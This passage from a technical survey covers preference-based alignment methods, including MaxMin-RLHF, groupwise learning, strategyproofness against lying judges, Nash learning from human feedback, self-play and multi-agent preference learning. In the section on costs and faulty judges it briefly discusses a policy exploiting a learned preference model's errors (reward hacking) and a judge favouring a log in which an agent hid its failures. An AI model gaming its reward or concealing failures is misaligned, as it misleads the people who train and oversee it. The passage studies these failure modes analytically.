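Zhong and colleagues choose the policy pessimistically. Their guarantee depends on how well each party's comparisons cover the best policy, and the party with the poorest coverage limits it.

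Comparisons leave the zero point of each party's reward undetermined. Zhong and colleagues fix it with the constant $c_0$, and they acknowledge that its value can change which policy is best. If $c_0$ rises by 1, every number in the two party columns rises by 1, and the geometric mean then favours policy I. Ranking policies by their average reward doesn't depend on the zero point, but it does depend on the scale of each party's rewards. If party 2's labellers are careless, their choices look like weak preferences, so a standard fit shrinks the party's rewards and gives it less influence on the policy.

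A fair average also doesn't guarantee that any single answer is a compromise. In one of the paper's examples, half the population values A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled comparisons split evenly on every pair. With a separate reward for each group, both the geometric mean and the worst-off rule select B, which gives everyone 0.5. This result depends on the restriction, in this part of the paper, to policies that always give the same answer to a prompt. A language model samples its answers, and one that gives A and C half the time each also averages 0.5 for each group.

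### Maximising the reward of the worst-off group

When nobody has recorded who belongs to which group, a program can try to infer the groups from the comparisons. According to Zhong and colleagues, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, MaxMin-RLHF, learns a mixture of reward models and then trains for the group that does worst. With the usual penalty, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \Big[\min_m V_m(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big].$$

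Its solution has the familiar closed form,

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_m w_m r_m(y)\Big),$$

where the weights $w_m$ add up to 1 and only the worst-off groups have positive weight. The method thus amounts to ordinary RLHF on a weighted average of the groups' rewards, with weights that depend on the outcome. In the example with two opposed halves, a reference policy that gives A and C equally often serves both halves equally well. The weights are then equal and the weighted reward is 0.5 for every answer, so training changes nothing. If the reference policy favours A, the half that prefers C gets more weight, and training shifts the policy towards C.

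The objective protects minorities, but a small group that dislikes every available answer can determine the policy for everyone else. It also requires reliable groups. Gölz and colleagues point out that people cannot be sorted into clusters when they are unlabelled and may make only one comparison each.

### Different answers for different people

If a chatbot has information about its users, it can give different users different answers. Suppose half the users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the other half have the opposite values. A policy that ignores these types gives users an average value of 0.5, but one that conditions on each user's type can give everyone 1.

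Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, study users who belong to several groups at once, such as older people and parents. Training a separate policy for each combination would split the data too finely, since ten groups can form 1,024 combinations. Their algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps one candidate policy and one weight per group and repeats four steps:

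1. When a user arrives, mix the candidates of that user's groups according to their weights.
2. Draw one answer from the mixture and another at random, and ask the user to compare them.
3. In each of the user's groups, raise the winner's probability and lower the loser's.
4. Give more weight to the groups whose candidates would have done better than the mixture.

The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the margin (wins minus losses) by which any fixed policy within the KL limit $\tau$ could beat it in group $k$ is at most on the order of

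$$\sqrt{\frac{(m-1)\big(1+\tau+\log(K/\delta)\big)}{T\,p_k}},$$

leaving out a term that grows extremely slowly with $T$. Here $m$ is the number of possible answers, $K$ is the number of groups, $T$ is the number of comparisons and $p_k$ is the group's share of the population. Adding groups costs little, but a group that makes up 1% of users needs ten times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10%. As the margin shrinks, every group's distortion falls to $D(\kappa)$ or lower, which Nash learning guarantees only for the population as a whole. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

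To test this, the researchers treated 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities, simulated one comparison per person in the training data, and measured distortion in six overlapping groups. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing 16 personas. The table gives the distortion in the worst-affected group.

| Policy | Coffee | Explanations |
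|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every answer equally often, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, both methods that learned a single policy did worse by this measure than the untrained policy. They raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups. GLHF's advantage over the untrained policy was small for coffee but much larger for the explanations, where the untrained policy gave one of two factually wrong answers a third of the time.

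The tests used four and six fixed options and simulated comparisons, and the researchers didn't train a language model. They chose the coffee groups by judgement after some exposure to the data. The approach also requires knowing each user's groups, and when group membership is unrelated to preferences, its guarantee is no better than $D(\kappa)$. Some decisions, such as how a robot behaves in a shared kitchen, must be the same for all users.

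### The case for social choice methods

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Conitzer and colleagues argue for applying it to alignment in their 2024 position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. A central reason, given in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), is that every objective for learning from preferences already implies a rule for collective decisions, whether or not the developers chose it. RLHF's rule resembles the Borda count, whose failures voting theorists have long known. For example, the Borda count can reject an option that beats every other option head to head, as happened to A in the five-person example.

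With an explicit rule, developers can state which properties they want and check whether the rule has them, but the theory doesn't determine which rule to use. Nash learning does better on distortion because distortion measures average utility, but a developer who cares most about the worst-off group would use a different measure.

Voting theory also doesn't apply directly to language models. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can write an unlimited number of answers, and the model changes while people are still judging. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* credits this objection to Dai and Fleisig. One practical difficulty is paraphrasing. If a model can word C in twenty ways and A in only one, random pairs will contain C far more often, which is enough to put B first in the five-person example.

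### Judges who misreport

People who know how a system combines judgements may gain by lying. In the five-person example, A's supporters can make A win if two of them claim to prefer C to B. B's total then falls from 1.4 to 1.0, below A's 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that RLHF in general creates this incentive.

Keeping the judges' rewards separate doesn't remove the incentive to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two judges and two features. Judge 1 values only the first feature and judge 2 only the second. Answer A has feature values (0.5, 0.5) and answer B has (0.75, 0). If both judges are honest, maximising the average reward selects A, and each judge gets 0.5. If judge 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, A's total reported reward falls from 1 to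 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75. The method then selects B, so judge 1 gets 0.75 and judge 2 gets 0. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF.

In another example, a single judge falsely claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody values. The other judges' honest preferences are too weak to outweigh this claim, so the method chooses an answer that is almost worthless to everyone.

A method is strategyproof if no judge can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case any strategyproof method with $k$ judges achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule with three or more possible winners must always follow one particular voter. A strategyproof rule that uses chance can mix such dictatorships with rules that choose between only two fixed options.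 Suppose five judges each have a different favourite answer worth 1 to them, a shared second choice worth 0.99, and almost no value for any other answer. Following one judge then gives an average reward of about 0.2, while the shared second choice gives 0.99.

To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues accept a small incentive to lie and make more assumptions about the problem. Their algorithm estimates each judge's weights on the features, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses a policy pessimistically. A median is harder to manipulate than an average. If five judges give a feature weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the average is 0.52 and the median is 0.5. If the last judge instead claims a weight of 9, the average rises to 2.14 but the median stays at 0.5.

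With $n$ comparisons from each of $k$ judges and $d$ features, a judge can gain at most on the order of $C_i\sqrt{d/n}$ by lying, where $C_i$ measures how well that judge's comparisons cover every possible policy. Pessimistic learning normally needs coverage of only one good policy, but a lie could push training towards any policy at all. If everyone is honest, the stated bound on the loss in average reward is on the order of

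$$\sqrt{\frac dk}+k\,C^*\sqrt{\frac dn},$$

where $C^*$ measures how well the judges' comparisons cover the best policy.

The method assumes that a policy can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. Under this assumption, only the sign of each median weight matters, so a judge who wants more of a feature gains nothing by exaggerating. But real features are often linked, as when a more detailed answer is also longer.

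The first term of the loss bound is also doubtful. The proof relies on the median approaching the average as the number of judges grows. This happens only if the two are equal in the whole population, as they are when opinions are spread symmetrically. Suppose 60% of judges give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, but with many judges the median stays at −0.1. The algorithm would minimise a feature that the group values on average, and more judges or comparisons wouldn't correct this.

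## Replacing the reward with a game between policies

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose one person ranks A over B over C, a second ranks B over C over A, and a third ranks C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward function that matched these majorities would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible.

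A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives the three answers the same score. It therefore predicts an even split on every pair, but the real split is always two to one. Several groups have responded by dropping the reward and training on the comparisons directly, treating them as a game between two policies.

### The preference game

Each player chooses a policy, both policies answer the same prompt, and a randomly chosen person picks the better answer. The payoff to policy $\pi$ against policy $\pi'$ is its win rate,

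$$P(\pi\succ\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y\succ y')\big],$$

where $P(y\succ y')$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$. The other player gets the rest, $1-P(\pi\succ\pi')$. The game is only a way to train one model, so it differs from the games between agents that act in a shared environment.

With the three answers above, this is a noisy version of rock, paper, scissors. A policy that always gives A loses two thirds of the time to one that always gives C. But suppose a policy gives each answer a third of the time. Any answer played against it then meets itself, an answer it usually beats and an answer it usually loses to equally often, so its win rate is

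$$\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac12 .$$

This mixture is a Nash equilibrium because, when both players use it, neither can gain by changing only its own policy. It is the only equilibrium here, because any unequal mixture loses to at least one answer more than half the time.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls such a policy a minimax winner, a term from social choice theory, and one always exists. If a single answer beats every other head to head, the minimax winner always gives that answer. In the earlier example with five people, that answer is A, but RLHF's fitted reward ranks B first because it follows the Borda count. The game and the reward can therefore lead to different answers even when the preferences contain no cycle.

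An answer's share in the equilibrium can differ from the share of people who rank it first. Suppose 40% of people hold the first ranking (A, B, C) and 30% hold each of the other two. A now beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The equilibrium policy gives A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. C gets as much as A, although fewer people rank it first, because it beats A. A reward fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks A first and C last.

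Swamy and colleagues also argue that the game keeps answers varied, whereas small errors in a reward model can eliminate that variety. But the game has the same weakness when there are only two answers. If 51% of people prefer A, or a faulty judge reports that they do, the equilibrium policy always gives A. The equilibrium mixes answers when preferences form a cycle. Otherwise, any variety has to come from the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

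### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) turned the game into a method for training language models. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. The preference model starts as a language model prompted to pick the better answer, and is then trained on human comparisons. A reward model is the special case in which this probability depends only on the difference between two scores, so a preference model can represent any preferences a reward model can, as well as cyclic ones.

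The preference model also depends less on which answers people happened to compare. A fitted reward can change with how often each answer appears in the data, as in the five-person example, but the probability that people prefer A to B doesn't. With limited data, a preference model will still be less accurate on pairs unlike those it was trained on.

Munos and colleagues keep the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy and apply it to both players. The first player's payoff becomes

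$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Without the KL term, the game can have many, as when two answers tie and every mixture of them is an equilibrium. The KL term removes the extra ones. Suppose two different policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, were both equilibria. Each would then have a payoff of one half against $\pi_2$. The policy halfway between them would have a win rate against $\pi_2$ equal to the average of theirs, but its KL divergence from the reference policy would be less than the average of theirs, because the divergence is strictly convex. Its payoff against $\pi_2$ would therefore exceed one half, so $\pi_2$ could not have been an equilibrium.

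The equilibrium satisfies an equation much like the closed form for RLHF, which Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write in terms of log-probabilities. In the notation used here it is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac1Z\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\,\succ\,\pi^*)/\beta}.$$

An answer's win rate against the equilibrium policy replaces its reward. Because $\pi^*$ appears on both sides of the equation, an algorithm has to search for a policy consistent with answers' win rates against that same policy.

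A lopsided reference policy shifts the equilibrium in a way that a fixed reward would not. Suppose the reference policy in the three-person cycle gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. Solving the equation gives:

| Regularisation strength | A | B | C | Highest win rate against this policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 62% |
| β = 1 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 62% |
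| β = 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 59% |
| β = 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 51% |
| No penalty | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% |

C's probability rises first because C beats A, the answer the reference policy favours. B's probability falls at first because B usually loses to A. If all three answers had equal scores, RLHF would keep the 80–10–10 split at every value of β.

The last column shows how much the penalty makes the equilibrium policy easier to beat. At β = 0.1, a policy that always gave C would beat the regularised equilibrium 59% of the time. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, treat the difference between the regularised and original equilibria as a bias and study an algorithm without the penalty. They prove that, after an initial phase, it converges quickly to an equilibrium of the original game, provided that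 some equilibrium gives every possible answer a positive probability. The three-way cycle meets this condition, but a language model's answers almost certainly don't, because gibberish loses to nearly everything and so has zero probability in any equilibrium.

Penalties also make the game differ from RLHF even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers whose rewards are 0, $\log 9$ (about 2.2) and $\log 2$ (about 0.7). Suppose the policy must give the first answer twice as often as the second. The policy with the highest average reward, 0.73, mixes those two and never gives the third. Yet a policy that always gives the third, with a reward of 0.69, beats this mixture 50.5% of the time. This happens because the second answer's large reward counts in full towards the mixture's average, but its win rate against the third answer can't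 exceed 100%.

### The Nash-MD algorithm

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, is a form of mirror descent, a method that makes a series of small updates and penalises the size of each one. It starts from the reference policy. With a step size $\eta$, each round has three steps:

1. Build an opponent by mixing the current policy with the reference policy: $\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha=\eta\beta$.
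2. Compute each answer's win rate against this opponent, $P(y\succ\pi_{\mathrm{mix}})$.
3. Multiply each answer's probability under the opponent by $e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_{\mathrm{mix}})}$ and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the next policy, $\pi_{t+1}$.

Suppose the reference policy gives answers A, B and C equally often, but the current policy gives them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. With β = 0.1 and η = 5, α is 0.5 and the opponent gives them 59%, 21% and 21% of the time. Against this opponent, A wins 50% of the time, B 44% and C 56%. The next policy gives A, B and C 57%, 15% and 28% of the time, which is much closer to the equal mixture.

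The pull towards the reference policy keeps the process from going round in circles. A policy that learns only to beat its latest self may move from A to C, then to B, then back to A. In many algorithms for games, the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium while the latest policy keeps circling it. That is little use for language models, since a developer would have to store and run many large networks to use the average. Nash-MD's latest policy converges. If the step size in round $t$ is $2/(\beta(t+2))$, then after $T$ rounds

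$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_T)\le\frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)} .$$

The guarantee is loose when β is small. At β = 0.1, the bound takes about 80,000 rounds to fall to 0.01. The guarantee also assumes the program can calculate and adjust every answer's probability exactly.

For a language model, the practical version samples one answer from the policy and one from the opponent, then uses the preference model to estimate the probability that the policy's answer is better. It reinforces that answer according to this probability minus one half, with the usual penalty. The opponent generates each token from a mixture of the policy's and the reference policy's next-token predictions, which isn't quite the same as mixing their probabilities for whole answers. Developers also set α separately from β. The policy plays against itself at α = 0 and against the reference policy at α = 1.

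### Why one policy can play itself

Training two policies against each other takes twice the memory and tends to be unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy is enough. Their argument uses the game's symmetry, meaning that if the first answer wins, the second loses by the same amount. If two players start from the same policy and use the same learning rule, each faces an opponent identical to itself, so both have the same losses and make the same update. They therefore stay identical in every round, which makes the second copy unnecessary.

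The self-play preference optimisation (SPO) algorithm samples several episodes from the current policy and has a judge compare every pair. Each episode's reward is the share of the others that it beats. With four episodes, one that beats two of the others gets a reward of 0.67. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raises the probability of episodes that won often. SPO does not require training a reward model, although the judge may be a trained preference model.

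The proof uses a learning rule with low regret, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. If the total regret after $T$ rounds is $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$, the average of the policies is within $2\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$ of a minimax winner. Total regret often grows as $\sqrt T$, in which case halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. The guarantee covers only the average policy, so the individual policies may still cycle, which Nash-MD was designed to stop.

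Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks with programmed preferences. When a single reward explained the preferences, SPO learned from fewer samples than methods that repeatedly refit a reward model. When some preferences were randomly reversed, SPO and these methods did about equally well. SPO also handled a rule that applied to the whole episode: earn as much reward as possible in the first three quarters without exceeding a limit in the last quarter. With cyclic preferences, SPO consistently found the minimax winner, while the reward-model method always settled on a single behaviour.

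### Reducing preferences to ordinary reinforcement learning

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that existing reinforcement learning algorithms can learn from many kinds of preference with little overhead, even though a comparison contains less information than a numerical reward.

Their first result covers preferences that come from a reward. They place a small program between the people and a standard learning algorithm. The program keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm needs an episode's reward, the program checks whether these functions roughly agree on how much better the episode is than one fixed baseline episode. If they do, it returns that value. Otherwise, it has people compare the two episodes many times, converts the episode's share of wins into a reward difference, and removes the functions that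 don't fit.

The learning algorithm then needs no more episodes than it would with real rewards, as long as it tolerates small errors in them. The number of human comparisons depends on how complicated the reward can be and how much error is tolerable, but not on how many episodes the algorithm runs. This number also scales with the inverse square of the smallest slope of the function that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities. For the logistic function and gaps of up to 6, this factor alone is about 164,000. The result requires the function to be known and never flat. Otherwise the best policy can be impossible to identify, as with the judge who never makes mistakes.

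Their second result covers arbitrary preferences, including cyclic ones, where the goal is the minimax winner (also called the von Neumann winner). They reduce this to finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game with ordinary rewards. Each player acts in its own copy of the environment, and only the comparison connects them. If people judge only the final state, both players can independently run existing algorithms for rewards that change over time, and the computation is practical for small environments or linear models. Preferences over whole episodes need a more complex algorithm.

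### From summaries to safety tests

Munos and colleagues ran the first test on a language model, using summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with three billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. At best, the preference model matched the human choice in about 78% of test comparisons and the reward model in about 76%. They then trained policies for 10,000 steps against different mixtures. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model, compared 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies, so the margin of error is at most 2.3 percentage points.

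| Weight of the reference policy in the opponent (α) | Win rate against the RLHF policy |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (reference policy only) | 14.8% |

Training against the reference policy alone did badly, probably because the policy soon won nearly every comparison and had little left to learn from. Mixing a small share of the reference policy into the opponent worked best. Between shares of 0.125 and 0.375, performance fell and then rose by more than the margin of error, which may reflect chance differences between training runs. Munos and colleagues say the test was not meant to show that Nash learning beats RLHF. The two methods used different judges in training and different regularisation strengths (0.008 and 0.05).

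Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that a single opponent is too narrow a test for a policy. In their game, each of $n$ policies competes against all the others:

$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}(y)\;\propto\;\Big(\prod_{j\ne i}\pi_j^{(t)}(y)\Big)^{\frac1{n-1}}\exp\Big(\frac{\eta}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}P\big(y\succ\pi_j^{(t)}\big)\Big).$$

Each new policy starts from the geometric mean of its opponents and gives more weight to answers that beat them on average. The average policy over rounds converges to an equilibrium if all players are compared by the same judge. Wu and colleagues report that the method consistently beat earlier Nash methods on tests of following instructions. But if all the policies start identical, the formula keeps them identical and reduces to one policy playing itself, however large $n$ is. The benefit must then come from the practical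 version, which uses weighted combinations of the policy's past versions as opponents. Another version, with several judges, has no convergence guarantee.

Horwitz and colleagues change the payoff instead of the number of players. Suppose one answer beats each of the opponent's answers 60% of the time. Another beats four fifths of them 75% of the time but always loses to the rest. Both have an average win rate of 60%, so they score the same in the ordinary game. A risk-sensitive game could score each answer by its conditional value at risk (CVaR), here its average win rate against the fifth of the opponent's answers it does worst against. That is 60% for the first answer and zero for the second. Entropic risk, a smoother alternative, gives bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the good ones. One policy can still play itself, but fast convergence is guaranteed only if β is large relative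 to the distortion the risk measure introduces.

They trained language models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels answers for helpfulness and harm. A policy won a comparison only if a language model preferred its answer and a separate harm model rated that answer safer. The opponents were three other models and five versions of the starting model, sampled at different temperatures. The table gives the average win rate on the worst eighth of prompts.

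| Test prompts | Ordinary game | Entropic risk | CVaR, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.1 ± 12.3% | 37.1 ± 9.5% | 36.8 ± 9.1% |
| Safety and helpfulness conflict | 33.8 ± 9.7% | 40.3 ± 8.9% | 37.2 ± 8.9% |
| Severe harm | 57.2 ± 5.7% | 60.9 ± 4.8% | 56.5 ± 5.6% |
| Mild harm | 50.8 ± 7.0% | 53.6 ± 7.1% | 49.4 ± 8.1% |

Entropic risk did better on all four sets, and in separate tests the risk-sensitive policies did as well as the ordinary ones on average. But the evidence is thin. Each test used 100 samples, so the worst eighth is about a dozen, and the spreads are close to or larger than the gains. The entropic column also shows the best of five risk settings, and a weaker entropic setting did worse than the ordinary game on both sets of harmful prompts.

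The main version also has a conceptual limit. Horwitz and colleagues want to protect people whom averages overlook, but this version's risk measure applies to the opponent's answers, and each win rate is already an average over people, so it can't distinguish an answer that 40% of people detest from one that 40% mildly disfavour. Their general framework can apply a risk measure across groups of people instead, but this requires data on the groups.

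### Costs and faulty judges

Comparing answers in pairs takes more computation than scoring them. A reward model scores 16 answers in 16 evaluations, but comparing all the pairs takes 120. Nash-MD also has to run both the current policy and the reference policy to generate each of the opponent's tokens. Learning the preferences can also be harder. For 100 answers, a reward model has to determine 99 differences, while arbitrary preferences involve 4,950 separate probabilities. A neural network has to generalise across these probabilities, and a few thousand human comparisons cover only a small part.

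A policy can still exploit errors in a learned preference model, although Munos and colleagues suggest that optimising preferences directly could avoid reward hacking. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the earlier worthless answer, which the reference policy gives once in a million times, beats every other answer, and that the others all tie with one another. The worthless answer's win rate is then 0.5 higher than theirs whatever the policy, so training multiplies its odds by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. It appears about 2% of the time at β = 0.05 and almost always at β = 0.008, the value in the summarisation test. Win rates are bounded, but as with any capped reward, that helps only if β is large enough.

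Judges can also break the symmetry that self-play depends on. If a language model favours whichever answer it reads first, its reported chances that A beats B and that B beats A no longer add up to 1. Asking in both orders and averaging restores the symmetry but requires twice as many judgements. The game doesn't correct errors that the judge makes in both orders, such as preferring a log in which an agent has hidden its failures. Language models also judged the results of the summarisation and safety experiments, so neither experiment shows how much people would have preferred the trained policies.

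### How often preferences cycle

If three people each ranked three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations (about 6%) would form a cycle. Real people's rankings aren't random, and agreement that some answers are plainly worse should make cycles rarer. A cycle also matters only if it is near the top, because if one answer beats all the others, the equilibrium without a penalty always gives that answer, however the rest are ordered.

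The summarisation test provides some indirect evidence. Among its 14 policies, every result larger than the margin of error fits a single ranking. The only cycles involve near-ties, such as one in which each policy beats the next by about 51 to 49. But the results are averages over many prompts from a single AI judge, so they could hide cycles on individual prompts or between different people. Xing, however, found more cycles in Chatbot Arena votes than chance would produce, although inattention may explain some of them.

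*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* has nonetheless led to a growing family of methods. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same regularised game to image-generating models, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) represents preferences as a weighted graph, which can also contain cycles. Both cite cyclic preferences as a reason to go beyond a single reward. The game can also help when preferences aren't cyclic, since it selects an answer that beats all the others even in cases where RLHF would not, and Gölz and colleagues' distortion guarantee applies with or without cycles. But a developer deciding whether the extra comparisons are worth paying for would need to know how often the two methods choose differently. Researchers could measure this by having the same people compare every pair among several good answers to each prompt. They could then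 count how often no answer beats all the others, and how often one does but a fitted reward ranks a different answer first.

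## Training several agents from preferences

Nash learning sets policies against each other only to train one model. In other problems, several agents act in the same environment. They might be cooks who share a kitchen, machines on a production line, or a person and an AI assistant. Each agent's best action depends on what the others do, and a single judgement of an episode may cover all of them.

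Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, $m$ agents see the state and choose their actions at the same time. Agent $i$ gets its own reward, which depends on every agent's action. The learner never sees these rewards. It has a fixed dataset of pairs of joint episodes, and each pair has one label per agent marking which episode was better for that agent. Each label follows the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to that agent's total reward in each episode.

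The goal is a Nash equilibrium, and the Nash gap measures how far a joint policy $\pi$ is from one:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\max_{\pi_i'}V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi)\Big].$$

Here $V_i(\pi)$ is agent $i$'s average total reward, and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' policies. Each term is what one agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs, so the gap is zero at an equilibrium.

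### Why data on the equilibrium are not enough

With one agent, a pessimistic learner only needs data that cover one good policy. Zhang and colleagues use two small games to prove that such coverage is not enough with several agents. The row player wants a high payoff and the column player wants a low one.

| Row player | Column player | Payoff in game 1 | Payoff in game 2 | In the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
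| Up | Left | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Up | Right | 1 | 0 | No |
| Down | Left | 0 | 1 | No |
| Down | Right | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

In game 1, Up is always better for the row player and Left is always better for the column player, so the equilibrium is Up and Left. In game 2, the equilibrium is Down and Right. The dataset contains both equilibria, but each has a payoff of 0.5 in both games, so judges split evenly between them whichever game is being played. A learner that saw the actual payoffs in this dataset couldn't tell the two games apart either.

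No algorithm can do well in both games. If the row player chooses Up with probability $p$ and the column player chooses Left with probability $q$, the Nash gap is $\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12(1-q)$ in game 1 and $\tfrac12p+\tfrac12q$ in game 2. The two gaps add up to 1, so the gap is at least 0.5 in one of the games, however many comparisons people make.

Pessimism lets a single agent avoid actions that the data barely cover, but it fails with several agents because an equilibrium depends on the rewards those actions would have earned. Up and Left is an equilibrium only if neither player would gain by switching alone, and the dataset has no example of such a switch.

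### Covering every one-player deviation

The second theorem shows that adding those examples is enough. Zhang and colleagues compare three kinds of coverage. The last column counts the joint actions the data must cover in a one-step game with three agents and ten actions each, if the equilibrium always uses the same actions.

| Coverage | What the data must cover | Joint actions |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy | The equilibrium | 1 |
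| Unilateral | The equilibrium, and every case in which one agent departs from it | 28 |
| Uniform | Every joint policy | 1,000 |

Let $U_{\mathcal D}(\pi)$ be the uncertainty that the dataset leaves about the rewards and state changes that a joint policy $\pi$ would meet. If $\pi^*$ is an equilibrium, their algorithm returns a policy $\hat\pi$ with

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\max_{i,\,\pi_i}\;U_{\mathcal D}(\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i}),$$

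leaving out factors for the number of agents, features and steps. The algorithm assumes that rewards and state changes are linear in known features. For every candidate joint policy, it makes a low estimate of what each agent earns by following the policy and a high estimate of what that agent could earn by departing from it. The difference is a cautious estimate of the gap, and the algorithm picks the policy for which the total is smallest. If the data cover every deviation from an equilibrium, both estimates are accurate there, so the equilibrium itself has a small estimated gap and the chosen policy's can't be larger.

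As stated, the bound never reaches zero if every joint action has its own feature, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward and some uncertainty remains after any number of them. In the single-agent case, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao avoided this by measuring features relative to a baseline answer. The same change should work here, because the Nash gap depends only on differences between total rewards. Zhang and colleagues also call unilateral coverage both necessary and sufficient, but their counterexample proves only that covering the equilibrium alone is not enough.

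*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends this line of work to partly corrupted datasets. Its algorithms first estimate each agent's reward using a method that tolerates corruption. The paper starts by assuming uniform coverage, the strongest condition in the table, then gives versions of the algorithms for other coverage conditions and other kinds of equilibrium.

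### A practical method

The algorithm in the theorem would take too long to run, so Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler method with three steps.

The first step fits a reward model for each agent and smooths its predictions over time. To the usual loss on comparisons, it adds

$$\frac{\alpha}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\big\|r(s_h,a_h)-r(s_{h+1},a_{h+1})\big\|^2,$$

where $r(s_h,a_h)$ holds the agents' predicted rewards at step $h$, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the smoothing. In the earlier three-step example, the squared jumps add up to 36 for rewards of (0, 0, 6) and to 0 for (2, 2, 2), so training prefers the second set, which is easier to learn from. Smoothing may also discourage shortcuts. Expert teams often open with a recognisable routine, and a reward model can learn to identify the experts by that routine instead of by what they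 achieve.

The second step trains a network to imitate the behaviour in the dataset. This copy, $\pi_b$, serves as the reference policy. The third step trains the agents together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big[\bar r(s_h,a_h)+\omega\log\pi_b(a_h\mid s_h)\Big].$$

Here $\bar r$ is the sum of the agents' predicted rewards after rescaling, and $\omega$ is the pessimism coefficient. (The paper writes it as $\beta$, but it isn't the regularisation strength.) For this step they used a value decomposition network, which learns the team's value as a sum of one term per agent, so each agent can choose its action using only its own term.

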